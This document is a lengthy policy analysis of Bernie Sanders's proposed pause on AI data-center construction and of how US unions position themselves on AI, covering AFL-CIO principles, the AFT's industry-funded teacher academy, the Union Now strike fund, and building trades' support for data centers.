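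Some of his supporting points were weaker. He compared AI with a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes customers sick, but in those examples the authorities step in after someone has been hurt. A new drug would have been a better comparison, because a company can't sell one until regulators approve it, and he wants a similar rule for AI. He also called the midterm results an "unmistakable message" after voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, but the bill he was promoting that day would not stop anyone from building one.

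### His answer on China

The usual objection is that a US pause would help China. Mittal, a former aide to Republican congressional leaders, argued in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that Americans would use just as much AI, but more of it would be made in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, thought the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

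Sanders rejects the idea of an AI race. In February he told the Senate that the winner would only be the first to put millions out of work or wreck the planet with AI, and called this "not a race anyone should win." Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes his April call for cooperation as a break with both parties.

The Chinese researchers at Sanders's Capitol meeting were Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, acknowledged a real rivalry between the two countries but wanted "safe zones" where they could work together on safety. In his May statement, Sanders asked Trump and Xi Jinping to let top scientists share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior. He pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev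 negotiated nuclear arms control at the height of the Cold War.

This answer is good if the danger is loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligence it can't control. It is weaker for ordinary commercial AI, where the leader does gain something and Chinese models could replace American workers as easily as American models could.

The Cold War comparison is also less helpful to Sanders than it looks. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The missile treaty the two men signed that December bound both sides and let each inspect the other. Sanders's proposed treaty would presumably work the same way, but under his bills the United States would stop its own work first and seek agreement afterward.

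### Does a halt follow?

If Sanders is right that AI will put millions of people out of work and that Congress has no plan for them, Congress should make one. To justify a halt to construction, he also needs to show that the job losses would come before the plan if construction continued, and that stopping it would delay the losses.

Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, accepts most of Sanders's premises but rejected a complete moratorium. He appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February and warned of a "new gilded age," according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, the Guardian's report of the event. Digital Watch's *Stanford speech warns of AI tsunami* reported that, instead of a moratorium, he would steer the growth of AI with standards for renewable energy and water efficiency and principles to stop a few billionaires from taking the wealth.

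Sanders told Vermonters that firm guidelines should come before the infrastructure. This is persuasive for the local effects of data centers, which can draw power and water for decades and are hard for a town to get rid of. It is less persuasive for jobs, because Congress could require employers to give notice or pay for retraining no matter how many data centers exist. Extinction is the clearest case for stopping first, because no later law could undo it. His December argument therefore comes closer to justifying a halt than his April one, but it supports halting the development of more capable models, wherever companies train them.

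In most of his speeches, Sanders says that a moratorium would give the country time. But Congress already had three years between the 2023 letter and his bill. He blames its inaction on campaign money, and another year would not change the influence of that money.

A better reply is that a halt would change what the companies want from Congress, though Sanders has not quite made this argument himself. The companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, so they have good reason to spend money to keep it from acting. Under a moratorium, their lobbyists would have to ask for a law, and members of Congress would also hear from investors and construction workers. Sanders came close to this argument in August, when he told the three chief executives that the Senate would act if they didn't, but he was using the threat of a law to get a pause.

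This reply gives him a reason to halt construction before the plan exists. But a Congress too dependent on the industry's money to protect workers would first have to pass a moratorium, which the industry would like even less. If it passed, the companies might back a cheap retraining program with a clause ending the moratorium, or fund candidates who would repeal it. And most employers that replace staff with AI don't build data centers, so the moratorium would put little pressure on them. Congress could get some of the same effect at a lower cost by setting a deadline for passing worker protections and halting construction only if it missed that deadline. Neither of Sanders's bills sets such a deadline.

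## What the union leaders beside Sanders want

Most of the labor leaders who appeared with Sanders in April would let companies keep building and using AI while Congress writes protections for workers. They want workers to help decide how employers use AI, and they want national law to set minimum protections for all workers, whether or not they have a union.

### The AFL-CIO's demands

The AFL-CIO has set out this position in the most detail. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles dated 15 October 2025, begins with a hopeful picture of technology that makes work better and safer. It then asks for rules under which:

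- employers tell workers what data they collect about them and how they use it, and collect it only with clear consent;
- a human reviews automated decisions, and workers can appeal AI-driven decisions about hiring, firing, pay, discipline and schedules without retaliation;
- AI companies get explicit consent and pay before training models on creative work, and performers and athletes have protection against the theft of their voices and likenesses;
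- employers negotiate with workers over new technology, and anyone whose job is at risk gets advance notice, income support and retraining;
- workers can override an AI system when their professional judgment tells them to, especially where lives are at stake;
- someone tests AI systems before and during use, and companies whose systems harm people pay significant penalties.

Shuler put it more bluntly in March 2026 at the federation's Workers First AI summit. According to Weykamp (2026), in *Punching In*, she wanted an agenda whose message to employers was "you can't surveil us in the bathroom" or "fire us by app just because a machine told you to." The AFL-CIO's principles describe real systems that alert managers when people talk in the bathroom, or when someone says the word "union."

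Employers could easily satisfy some of these rules on paper. An employee whose boss asks for consent to monitoring may not feel free to refuse, and a manager could approve 200 dismissals with one click and claim to have reviewed them. The AFL-CIO partly anticipates the second problem by asking for "meaningful" human review and explanations that workers can understand. A union can refuse consent on behalf of everyone, which is easier than one employee refusing alone.

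The demand to bargain would probably change the most. Suppose a hospital whose contract reserves technology decisions to management buys software that predicts how many nurses each ward needs. The nurses' union could negotiate over transfers and retraining, but the hospital would already have chosen the software. The AFL-CIO wants the negotiation to cover that choice too. The union still couldn't veto the software, because American law requires the two sides to bargain in good faith but not to agree.

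None of the October demands limits how many people an employer may replace. The federation wrote that AI should not become a tool to "jettison millions of workers," but a company could still cut most of its staff if it gave notice, bargained and paid for retraining. Sanders's moratorium bill is stricter because it requires policies to prevent displacement.

In June the federation moved somewhat closer to him. Delegates to its convention in Minneapolis easily passed AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026), which promises to use bargaining, legislation and executive action "to prevent job loss and degradation." It also calls on government, employers and technology companies to share responsibility for a stronger safety net. The resolution repeats the headings of the October principles and commits the federation to a campaign for worker-protection laws in every state, presumably because Congress has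 been slow. It would bar government offices from using AI to make decisions about people's rights or as an excuse to cut jobs. It calls for union labor on data centers but does not call for a halt to them.

The delegates wanted workers to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" leaves room for refusing a particular system, though the resolution doesn't explain who could refuse or on what grounds. Its AI section ends by telling politicians that they can't stand with both Big Tech's drive for profit and working people.

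Shuler also differs from Sanders on public ownership. In June, he proposed giving the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. Asked about a government stake that month, she told Semafor's Mueller that this was not "necessarily" labor's vision of a better economy. She would rather win workers a share through bargaining and law.

### Why contracts are not enough

Weingarten argues for national law because union contracts reach too few workers. Only about 10% of workers are in unions, she told Bloomberg Government, so bargaining "contract by contract, court by court" cannot spread the benefits of AI or contain its harms.

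Contracts are also slow to change. The UAW won its current agreements with the Detroit carmakers after its 2023 strike, which began when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Gruenberg (2026), in *UAW’s Fain claims re-election with two-thirds of the vote*, dates the next round of talks to May 2028.

Competition makes the problem worse, as Sean McGarvey, the president of the construction unions' federation, has explained. In OpenAI's *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026), the transcript of a March event, he recalls that painters' contracts 30 years ago required a brush and roller, although spray machines had existed for at least 20 years. Nonunion contractors sprayed, covered more wall with fewer people and won the work, and the union lost members. McGarvey concluded that unions should embrace new technology. But his story also supports Weingarten's position, because a rule that binds only union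 employers can push work to their nonunion competitors, while a national law would bind both.

Labor scholars see more value in contracts than her complaint suggests. Robert Bruno of the University of Illinois told Bloomberg Government that an issue usually reaches state or federal policy only after pressure from individual workplaces. On this view, bargaining contract by contract is how unions get a national law. That may well be right, but workers who depend on that law have no protection until it passes.

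### Who makes new machines safe

According to the AFT, Shuler said at the April press conference that "workers were the ones who made every industrial revolution safe." After the June convention, the North Shore AFL-CIO, the federation's branch in northeast Ohio, said that workers had fought for safety laws, retirement security, bargaining rights and the labor standards that helped build the middle class.

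Her argument is strongest on who knows about a machine's faults and who has a reason to report them. The people who use a machine all day are usually the first to discover how it fails, and they have the most to lose when it does. An engineer in another city may never hear about the fault, and a manager who has just paid for the system has a reason to play it down. This is why the AFL-CIO wants workers involved in publicly funded AI research as well as in bargaining. A union also lets workers report faults with less fear of being fired.

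"Every" is an exaggeration, since inspectors, reformers, engineers and legislators helped too. Weingarten, a former history teacher, takes a much darker view of the same history. At the OpenAI event she said the country had been through many industrial changes and "we've done all of them poorly." The two views are compatible, because workers often won protection long after the machines had hurt people. Congress did not pass the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main federal law on workplace safety, until 1970. If employers adopt AI faster than they adopted factory machinery, workers will need protections earlier than they did in the past. Sanders could use this history to argue for a pause.

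### Fain's argument from dignity

Fain's argument would hold even if AI eliminated no jobs. "We will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI," he said in April, according to Shapero. He was adapting the preamble to the UAW's *Constitution of the International Union* (2022), which is more accusatory than the press reports implied. It accuses management of designing work to make workers "an adjunct to the tool rather than its master," which it says robs them of their dignity as adults.

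A warehouse worker might wear a headset that directs her to each shelf, times her and reports her if she stops. She has a job and may be well paid, but she makes almost no decisions. Neither a guaranteed income nor retraining for another job run the same way would help with this. The preamble's remedy is a right to take part in decisions "before such decisions are made," which is close to what the AFL-CIO means by bargaining over AI.

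One objection is that machines often make work more dignified. A robot that lifts engine blocks saves a worker's back, and software that fills in forms leaves time for more interesting things. Fain's argument allows for this because his complaint is about who controls the tool. His argument gives workers a strong claim to a say in how the software runs, but a weaker claim to keep a job that a machine could do, unless the job is worth having for its own sake, as Sanders seems to believe.

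### What AI threatens in each job

Autoworkers have the most straightforward fear, that robots will take over their work. Part of the UAW's answer is shorter hours, which its constitution lists among the union's aims. Fain's 32-hour week is a fifth shorter than the usual 40. If new machines did a fifth of the work in a plant, the company could dismiss a fifth of the workers, or it could keep everyone on a four-day week at the same pay. With the second option, the workers would get the gain from the machines, and the company would save nothing on wages.

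Teachers worry more about losing control of the classroom than about being replaced soon. AFT members adopted the union's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* at their convention on 18 July. They oppose AI tools that elementary pupils use directly, want a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, and object to software that monitors and scores teachers. They also go further than the AFL-CIO by claiming a right to refuse unnecessary, unsafe or untested systems that an employer adopts without consultation. Leah Van Dassor, who leads the teachers' union in St. Paul, told Sparks (2026) in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that she would welcome AI that made her job faster and easier, "but only as long as people are still making the deep decisions."

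For nurses, the danger is deskilling, in which a job requires less training and judgment, so an employer can fill it more cheaply. Jamie Brown told the AFL-CIO convention that the billionaires promoting AI have "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us," Axios reported. Patients are also at risk. If software rates a patient as stable but the nurse thinks he is getting worse, she needs to be able to act on her judgment without being punished. The right to override AI therefore matters more to nurses than to most workers. Weingarten, whose union also represents many nurses and university staff, said at the OpenAI event that those members trusted its handling of AI less than schoolteachers did, because of the disruption and displacement in their fields.

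Flight attendants are harder to replace because federal safety rules require roughly one for every 50 seats. An airline could not replace them with machines unless the government changed the rules, though it could still use AI to schedule, monitor or discipline them. Nelson's reported remarks in April were about regulation in general, but her members already know how a legal minimum protects their jobs, which may be one reason she wants regulation to come first.

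### The teachers' union and the AI companies' money

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in Manhattan that Weingarten's union, the AFT, announced in July 2025. Wilkins contrasted their $23 million with Weingarten's criticism of the industry. According to the AFT, the academy aims to train 400,000 educators over five years, about a tenth of American teachers. The funding amounts to less than $60 for each of them. OpenAI pledged $10 million of the total, including $2 million in computing access, engineering help and other support instead of cash.

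In return, the companies get what Fortune (2025) described as an opportunity to "make inroads into schools and win over students." Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) questioned in its headline whether teachers would benefit. Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, quoted in *An Uncomfortable Union*, object to teaching ethical use of AI at all, because they think companies built AI on plagiarized work and for their own benefit.

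Weingarten's first reason for taking the money was that nobody else was offering any. "We went to them — they didn't come to us," she told Fortune. She also thinks teachers have to understand AI, whatever their opinion of it. At the OpenAI event, she described school systems that had introduced a much-praised tool that failed on its first day, and others that had kept AI out and left teachers far behind their pupils. When the academy offered a webinar, 1,200 people signed up.

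The AFT hasn't called for a halt to AI, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. A union can train its members to use a technology while asking Congress to regulate it. The money doesn't seem to have kept Weingarten quiet, either. In May 2026 she proposed a tax on the big technology companies and a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. She told Sparks that the funders had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, but had been slow to accept the academy's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products.

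Two of the three have since acted on AI. On 9 September, the AFT announced a standard with Microsoft that becomes legally enforceable once it is part of a school district's contract, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft agreed not to train AI on student or teacher data except for narrow safety and security purposes, Common Dreams reported. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026) reported a similar agreement in November, which applies automatically to districts already using Anthropic's product for teachers. It bars anyone from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising, and keeps educators responsible for important decisions about students.

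Weingarten wants the standard made law, and so do some of her critics. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, complained that the Microsoft deal left too much of the burden on schools and that legislators should have set rules for the whole industry. The agreements are another example of the contract-by-contract approach that Weingarten finds inadequate.

It is fairer to criticize the AFT for depending on its funders than for hypocrisy. A union that relies on three companies for its main AI training program risks losing their support if it quarrels with them, and outsiders can't know what it might have demanded without their money. The AFT seems to recognize the problem, at least in research. In its July resolution, it called for a research consortium free of industry funding, but also promised to promote the academy that the industry funds.

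### Fain's re-election

UAW members re-elected Fain by mail ballot in October, and he began a new four-year term on the 16th, according to *Unofficial Results of the 2026 UAW International Officer Election* (Mayhugh, 2026). Gruenberg reported that Fain won 68% in the unofficial count against four rivals, the nearest of whom had about 14%. Fain's platform included "Combat artificial intelligence and automation."

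This was one item in a long list of promises that also included higher wages, retiree health care and less forced overtime. *The Militants' Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026) emphasized the 2023 strike and the record contracts it produced. The campaign also involved disputes over union spending, Fain's conflict with the union's federal monitor and the war in Gaza. Common Dreams' *'The Membership Has Spoken'* (2026) opened with a victory statement about "taking on corporate America" and reversing wealth inequality.

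The result shows that Fain's stance on AI did not lose him the presidency. It doesn't show how many members voted for him because of that stance, and it is even weaker evidence of support for a pause, which he has not clearly endorsed. A poll that the AFL-CIO released in May is more direct evidence of workers' views because it asked about AI, though it doesn't show what autoworkers in particular think. Ryan (2026), in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*, reported that workers favored limits on AI in the workplace by wide margins and trusted unions more than either party to push for protections. The federation had an obvious interest in that answer.

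## Union Now and the plan to strengthen unions

Weingarten wants national rules on AI because union contracts cover so few workers. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, is also trying to get far more workers into unions. Four days before the 16 April press conference, she launched Union Now, a nonprofit that collects donations for workers who are organizing, striking or contesting a dismissal. If it succeeds, more workers will have a union to bargain for them when employers bring in AI.

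### The rally at Terminal 5

Nelson hosted Union Now's launch on Sunday, 12 April 2026, at Terminal 5, a concert hall on Manhattan's West Side. Common Dreams described the same event as the launch of a movement to "expand worker power across the country."

Mayor Zohran Mamdani, marking 100 days in office, gave one of the main speeches, and Sanders spoke last. Many of the other speakers were workers whose campaigns had gone on for years. Steve Buckley works at a Manhattan store of the outdoor retailer REI, where he and his colleagues formed the chain's first union in 2022. Ten more stores followed, but four years later he still had no contract. Jerome Sloss, who delivers for Amazon, said the colleagues he tried to organize were often too tired and too worried about their bills to listen. Brittany Norris, who is organizing flight attendants at Delta, said strikes and public protests cost money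 as well as time. Workers from Starbucks, Microsoft and Whole Foods also spoke, according to Whitney Curry Wimbish, who covered the rally for The American Prospect.

Large unions have trouble with first contracts too. People's World's *Weingarten, AFA’s Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit* quotes Weingarten as saying that 76 of the 283 groups of workers the AFT had organized since 2022 still had no contract.

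AI was a small part of the event. Mamdani warned that "AI and robots are coming for human jobs," but moved straight on to the erosion of worker protections and companies that treat exploitation as a business model. Sanders said workers would be "thrown out on the street with no recourse" if Trump and his fellow oligarchs got their way. He was talking about wealth and political power in general, though he used almost the same words about AI four days later. *Can America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?*, Fuller's Rolling Stone article about the rally, describes him more explicitly discussing how labor can cope with the "most consequential, by far, industrial revolution in the history of the world."

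Wimbish and People's World covered the rally at length without mentioning AI. CWA, the parent union of Nelson's flight attendants, did not mention it either in its shorter account. They concentrated on wages, dismissals and first contracts. Nelson would probably have wanted this fund even without AI.

### Why Nelson thinks money is the obstacle

Nelson told Wimbish that "our world is screwed up because union density is so low." Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, is about 10% nationally and about a third in the public sector. According to People's World, private-sector density reached 33% in the 1950s and 1960s and is now 7%. Nelson (2026) gives a slightly lower current figure, barely one worker in 17, in *How to Win the Next 250 Years for the Working Class*.

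About 70% of Americans approve of unions. At the launch, Nelson treated this as the share of workers who want a union, saying that 70% want one and only 10% have one. But people can approve of unions without wanting to join one. A better measure of demand is an Economic Policy Institute estimate, cited by Wimbish, that 60 million workers would join a union if they could. That is around 40% of employees, so Nelson exaggerated, but it is about four times the number who belong to a union.

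Support for unions also drops when pollsters ask whether they should have more power. A record 47% of Americans said yes in a Gallup poll that Axios reported and The Stand, a labor news site, excerpted. The same poll found that 52% of Republicans approved of unions, so a fund for workers might find donors beyond Sanders's own supporters.

Nelson thinks so many workers who want a union don't have one partly because organizing is hard on the people who do it. Some have two jobs and no free evenings, and others lose their only job for trying to organize.

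*What Starbucks Taught Me About Union-Busting* (Brisack, 2026) describes how Starbucks fired workers who were organizing. Jaz Brisack, who helped found the baristas' union in Buffalo, assured a worried colleague named Cassie Fleischer in 2021 that the company would not fire her. Brisack believed there were too many organizers for Starbucks to single anyone out. The union won its first elections that December. In February 2022 Starbucks fired seven workers who were organizing a store in Memphis, then others around the country, starting with Fleischer. Organizers scrambled to set up online appeals for workers who had lost their pay. Some appeals did well, but others had to support too many people, such as the one for workers in Ithaca, New York, after Starbucks closed every store there.

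Firing someone for organizing is illegal, but the National Labor Relations Act, the main law on private-sector unions, provides no fines for it. A company that loses the case usually has to offer the job back and pay the lost wages, minus anything the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. The case can take years, and by then the co-workers who saw the dismissal may have given up on the union, which could be worth far more to the company than the back pay.

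A grant from Union Now would let a dismissed organizer pay her rent while she fights the case. It might also make her co-workers less afraid of being next. But it wouldn't restore her daily contact with them, which is often what the company wanted to end.

### How the fund is meant to work

Nelson came up with the idea for Union Now. Others who helped form it include Faye Guenther, who leads a large local of the grocery workers' union in Washington state; Richard Bensinger, a former AFL-CIO organizing director; Jon Hiatt, a former AFL-CIO general counsel; and Courtney Laudick, a lobbyist for National Nurses United. Both unions whose leaders explicitly backed a slowdown at the April press conference therefore had people involved in starting Union Now. Wimbish also lists the labor journalist Hamilton Nolan, but LRI Online's *Big Labor's New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026) notes that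 he has no formal role and has described his help as informal.

Union Now plans to give money to three groups:

- workers who are organizing a union, for example to replace the income from a second job so that they have time for the campaign;
- workers whose employer has illegally fired them for organizing, while they contest the dismissal or look for other work;
- workers on strike, especially those who want their employer to recognize their union or agree to a first contract.

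Nelson named Amazon, Delta and Starbucks as likely early targets because she thinks big victories there would help every other campaign. In April the group had not decided how to approve grants and was considering a council of workers. The decision matters because Nelson's own union would gain Delta's flight attendants as members if that campaign succeeded. The Delta campaign may well deserve a grant. Warren (2026), the Massachusetts senator, wrote in September that she had received reports of the airline threatening pay and benefits and encouraging new employees to report colleagues who mentioned a union. But someone who would benefit from a grant shouldn't be the one to approve it, and an independent council would help prevent that.

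An ordinary strike fund belongs to one union, which funds it with members' dues and pays it out under fixed rules. In a past strike at Columbia University, student workers received $275 a week from the UAW's fund if they signed in for 10 hours of picketing, according to Student Workers of Columbia's *All Hardship Fund Q's!*. Workers who have just formed a union have paid little or nothing in dues. Some belong to a big union that will support them anyway, but an independent union may have almost no reserves. Union Now can accept money from people who have never been in a union and spend it on workers in any industry.

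Our Revolution Media's *The Strike Fund America Never Had* (2026) adds that a national strike fund would help unions in bargaining. A company that can estimate how much money a local union has can work out roughly when the strikers will have to come back, and wait until then. This would be harder if the strikers could draw on a national fund of unknown size. The argument seems right, but it conflicts with the commentary's concern that the fund should be open about its donors and grants. The more Union Now publishes about its finances, the easier it becomes for an employer to estimate how long a strike can last.

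The article describes an earlier centralized strike fund, although Wimbish said the American labor movement had never had one. In the 1930s and 1940s, the mine workers and clothing workers paid for organizing drives in the car and steel industries through a central fund at the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation that later merged into the AFL-CIO. The UAW grew out of those drives. Giving money directly to activists isn't new either, since Coworker Fund's *Worker Funds* already offers individual workers grants for expenses such as legal fees. Union Now is unusual in combining a national strike fund with an appeal to the general public.

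The older fund relied on the treasuries of established unions. Wimbish thinks Union Now will probably need similar help, along with thousands of the small donors who support Sanders, Mamdani and Ocasio-Cortez. A spokesman said several unions were interested in contributing. In April it was unclear whether the politicians would lend their mailing lists, which might help Union Now more than their speeches. The speakers at the rally didn't say who had provided the start-up money, and People's World could not find the names on the group's website.

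Nelson planned to see how much money had come in after four to six weeks, by late May at the latest, and then start sending it to workers. She had not made any final grants when Wimbish's article appeared on 20 April. In her essay of 30 June, she described the fund's purpose but did not say how much it had raised or paid out.

LRI Online, which advises employers on labor relations, predicted that workers "might not ever see any of that money" because unions would keep it. It offered no evidence about Union Now, which was 11 days old. In the same article, it urged companies in retail, food service and aviation to assess their weaknesses before the fund became established, so it apparently thought some of the money might reach workers.

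### What a strike would cost

If 1,000 workers strike for ten weeks and each receives $275 a week, as the UAW paid at Columbia, strike pay totals $2.75 million. At $500 a week, which the UAW paid during its 2023 strike against the Detroit carmakers, the total is $5 million. A striker who normally earns $1,000 a week would live on between a quarter and a half of her usual pay, and her employer might also stop contributing to her health insurance.

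To raise $2.75 million, Union Now would need about 100,000 donations of $27, the average that Sanders often quoted in his 2016 presidential campaign. That is possible with his mailing list but very hard without it. Unions that appeal to the public on their own usually raise far less. NAH Union's online appeal for its strike fund raised $5,113 from 85 donors, enough to pay 18 strikers for a week at the Columbia rate. Foundations give more, but not on this scale. When KTAR's *Foundations embrace organized labor with $20 million plan* reported on an effort to expand the LIFT Fund, which supports workers' groups, the fund was making grants of about $2 million a year, an amount that one medium-sized strike would have used up.

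The UAW had about $825 million in its strike fund when it struck in 2023, enough to pay for 165 strikes like the one above at the higher rate. But if all of its roughly 146,000 members at the three carmakers had walked out together, the strike would have cost the union $73 million a week and emptied the fund in about 11 weeks. This is one reason the union struck a few plants at a time.

The strike by 4,000 graduate workers at Harvard, which began on 21 April, would be a poor choice for Union Now to support, although Our Revolution Media described it as exactly the sort of dispute Union Now was built for. The workers belong to the UAW and can use its strike fund, and even at $275 each, supporting them would cost the new charity $1.1 million a week.

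Union Now could do more with the same money by supporting dismissed organizers. For $2.6 million, it could pay 100 of them $500 a week for a year. Any one campaign has few of these people, and their dismissal can end it, so a small fund would probably make the most difference here.

### Would stronger unions help with AI?

Mamdani called higher union density the most effective tool against income inequality. A similar argument applies to AI. An employer can ignore a non-union worker who objects to a new system. A union can demand negotiations, and the threat of a strike gives the employer a reason to compromise. Staff at ProPublica, the investigative news organization, held a 24-hour strike on 8 April, with AI among the issues in dispute. Poynter (2026) reported that their union, which has about 150 members, had been negotiating its first contract since December 2023.

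That is more than two years, during which AI companies released several generations of models. Bargaining at ProPublica has been slower than most, but the average time to a first contract is still 465 days, according to an analysis cited by the Economic Policy Institute. Brisack explains that the duty to bargain in good faith is hard to enforce. After a long case, the usual remedy is an order to resume bargaining. Strikers also take a risk that no grant can remove, because an employer may permanently replace people who strike over pay or AI, though not those who strike over its illegal conduct.

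Delta is harder still because airlines fall under a separate law, the Railway Labor Act, which forbids a strike over a new contract until federal mediators release the two sides from talks and a 30-day cooling-off period ends. Union Now could help Delta's flight attendants organize, but strike pay would be no use to them for a long time.

Congress could change some of this. The Faster Labor Contracts Act would set a timetable for first-contract talks, with mediation if they stall. The broader PRO Act would remove many obstacles to forming a union. *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (People's World, 2026) argued before the midterms that no such bill could pass unless the results favored labor. Democrats won both chambers in November, but these bills would face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as Sanders's own legislation.

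Even with better laws, unions would have to grow faster than they have in decades. One percentage point of union density is about 1.45 million workers. Starbucks baristas have unionized more than 600 stores since 2021, in one of the most celebrated recent campaigns. If each store employs 20 people, that is about 12,000 workers, and raising density by one point would take about 120 campaigns of that size. Nelson hopes that victories will spread, as they did from Buffalo, but they would have to spread much further to reach most workers within the ten years in which Sanders expects AI to transform their jobs.

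Automation can also weaken strikes. A strike works because the employer loses money when people stop working, and it loses less if machines carry on without them. When CWA and other unions led about 675,000 telephone workers out on strike in August 1983, most calls still went through because customers dialed them directly and the switching equipment needed no operator. The workers won a raise after three weeks, but they could not shut down the telephone system as operators once could.

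AI could do the same to strikes in call centers, offices and newsrooms. Nelson's members would keep most of their power as long as the law requires flight attendants on every flight. Workers who can be replaced by software have the most leverage before their employer installs it, and many of them do not yet have a union.

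## Why construction unions oppose a halt to data centers

AI has so far strengthened the unions of electricians, pipefitters, laborers and other building trades, because technology companies need their members to build data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 such unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, wants the companies to keep building and to use union labor. A moratorium would take jobs from NABTU's members now to prevent losses that other workers might suffer later.

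### How much work data centers provide

Bloomberg Law put data centers at 2.3% of all US construction spending in April 2026, or about $50 billion a year. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) gave a share of nearly 30%, but that would be about $650 billion a year, so the figure probably refers to a narrower category of construction.

In a few places, though, data centers are the main source of union work. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) quotes union officials' estimates that data centers supply at least 40% of the hours worked by construction union members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by an electricians' local in the Washington area. In Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), an apprentice electrician in Columbus says they provide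 60% of her local's work. A halt would therefore take away a much larger share of work from these locals than from construction unions nationally.

Electricians have the most at stake. Electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70% of the construction cost of a typical data center, according to *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026), from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). Data centers also need power plants. Levy reports that a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania, where plants had been shutting down, recruited no apprentices for four years and then assembled a class of more than 200.

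Apprentices matter so much to these unions because most of their training happens on the job. A local can train only as many people as contractors will employ, and an apprentice whose site closes may have nowhere to finish her training. In a July guide for its members, the pipefitters' union reports that its Local 602 gained more than 450 apprentices and more than 1,600 members over four years of data center work, bringing its membership to over 6,500 (United Association, 2026).

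Data center work also pays well. Fraser Patterson, who runs a hiring platform for construction workers, told Fortune (2025) that the average salary on other kinds of projects was $62,000, and that looser budgets let some contractors pay more on data centers. But the conditions can be rough. An electricians' steward working 58-hour weeks on an Amazon data center near Silicon Valley told Labor Notes he couldn't wait to leave.

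### The agreement with OpenAI

On 11 March 2026, NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, and Sam Altman announced a partnership between the construction unions and OpenAI, set out in a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI promised money for TradesFutures, a nonprofit that prepares people for construction apprenticeships. According to NABTU (2026), the partners would also work together on labor standards, safety, policy and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). The announcement did not promise union labor at every OpenAI site.

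The companies benefit from the unions' political help. Residents who distrust a technology executive may listen to a local electrician, and Levy found that union members were sometimes the only people who spoke in favor of a project at a crowded public meeting. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that it was "helpful to have us in the room."

McGarvey announced the first labor agreement under the memorandum on 20 April, four days after Sanders's press conference. It covers a campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Saline Township, Michigan. Contractors expect to employ more than 2,500 union workers and apprentices there, according to NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). In October 2025, five months before the memorandum, Michigan's governor had already promised 2,500 union construction jobs at the site, so the agreement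 probably made that promise binding rather than creating new jobs.

McGarvey made the announcement at NABTU's annual conference in Washington. Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Representative Greg Casar spoke there the next day, according to NABTU's list of speakers (NABTU, 2026). Shuler had stood beside Sanders less than a week earlier, and Casar later introduced the superintelligence bill with him. NABTU also announced a training partnership with Microsoft that week, and one with Meta followed in August, according to *Meta partners with North America's Building Trades Unions* (Hutchinson, 2026).

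### Where the unions stand

In May, the electricians' union asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), which has half a million members, took the same position on 25 August. LIUNA (2026) wrote, "Moratoriums on data center construction are not the answer," and urged other states to copy Pennsylvania's new standards for developers.

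In September, unions representing electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers, insulators and sheet metal workers joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS in a new campaign group. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group would work in seven states and hoped to prevent moratoriums by helping officials write standards.

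In July New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium, through an executive order that stopped new permits until the state had written rules for the largest data centers (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*). The pipefitters' guide that month attributed opposition to "small groups of vocal residents." But surveys cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed local data centers had risen from 49% in March to 61% in July.

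Construction unions usually say they want regulation instead of a ban, but they have opposed some measures short of a ban and supported others. Levy reports that unions worked against a proposal in Illinois to make data centers supply their own energy, and against ending a sales tax exemption in Virginia. Plautz found that a Colorado state senator added tax incentives to her bill to win labor support, and that the unions still opposed it. Unions in Maine supported a bill to study restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban, and union leaders helped write the standards that Pennsylvania's governor proposed in May. The unions seem willing to accept rules they have helped write, as long as construction continues.

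The AFL-CIO has no formal position for or against the moratorium, but its delegates' June resolution, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (AFL-CIO, 2026), assumes that construction will continue. It calls for union members to run and maintain data centers as well as build them, and for any tax breaks to come with labor standards and a way to recover the money if a company breaks its promises. It also describes domestic data centers as important to privacy and national security.

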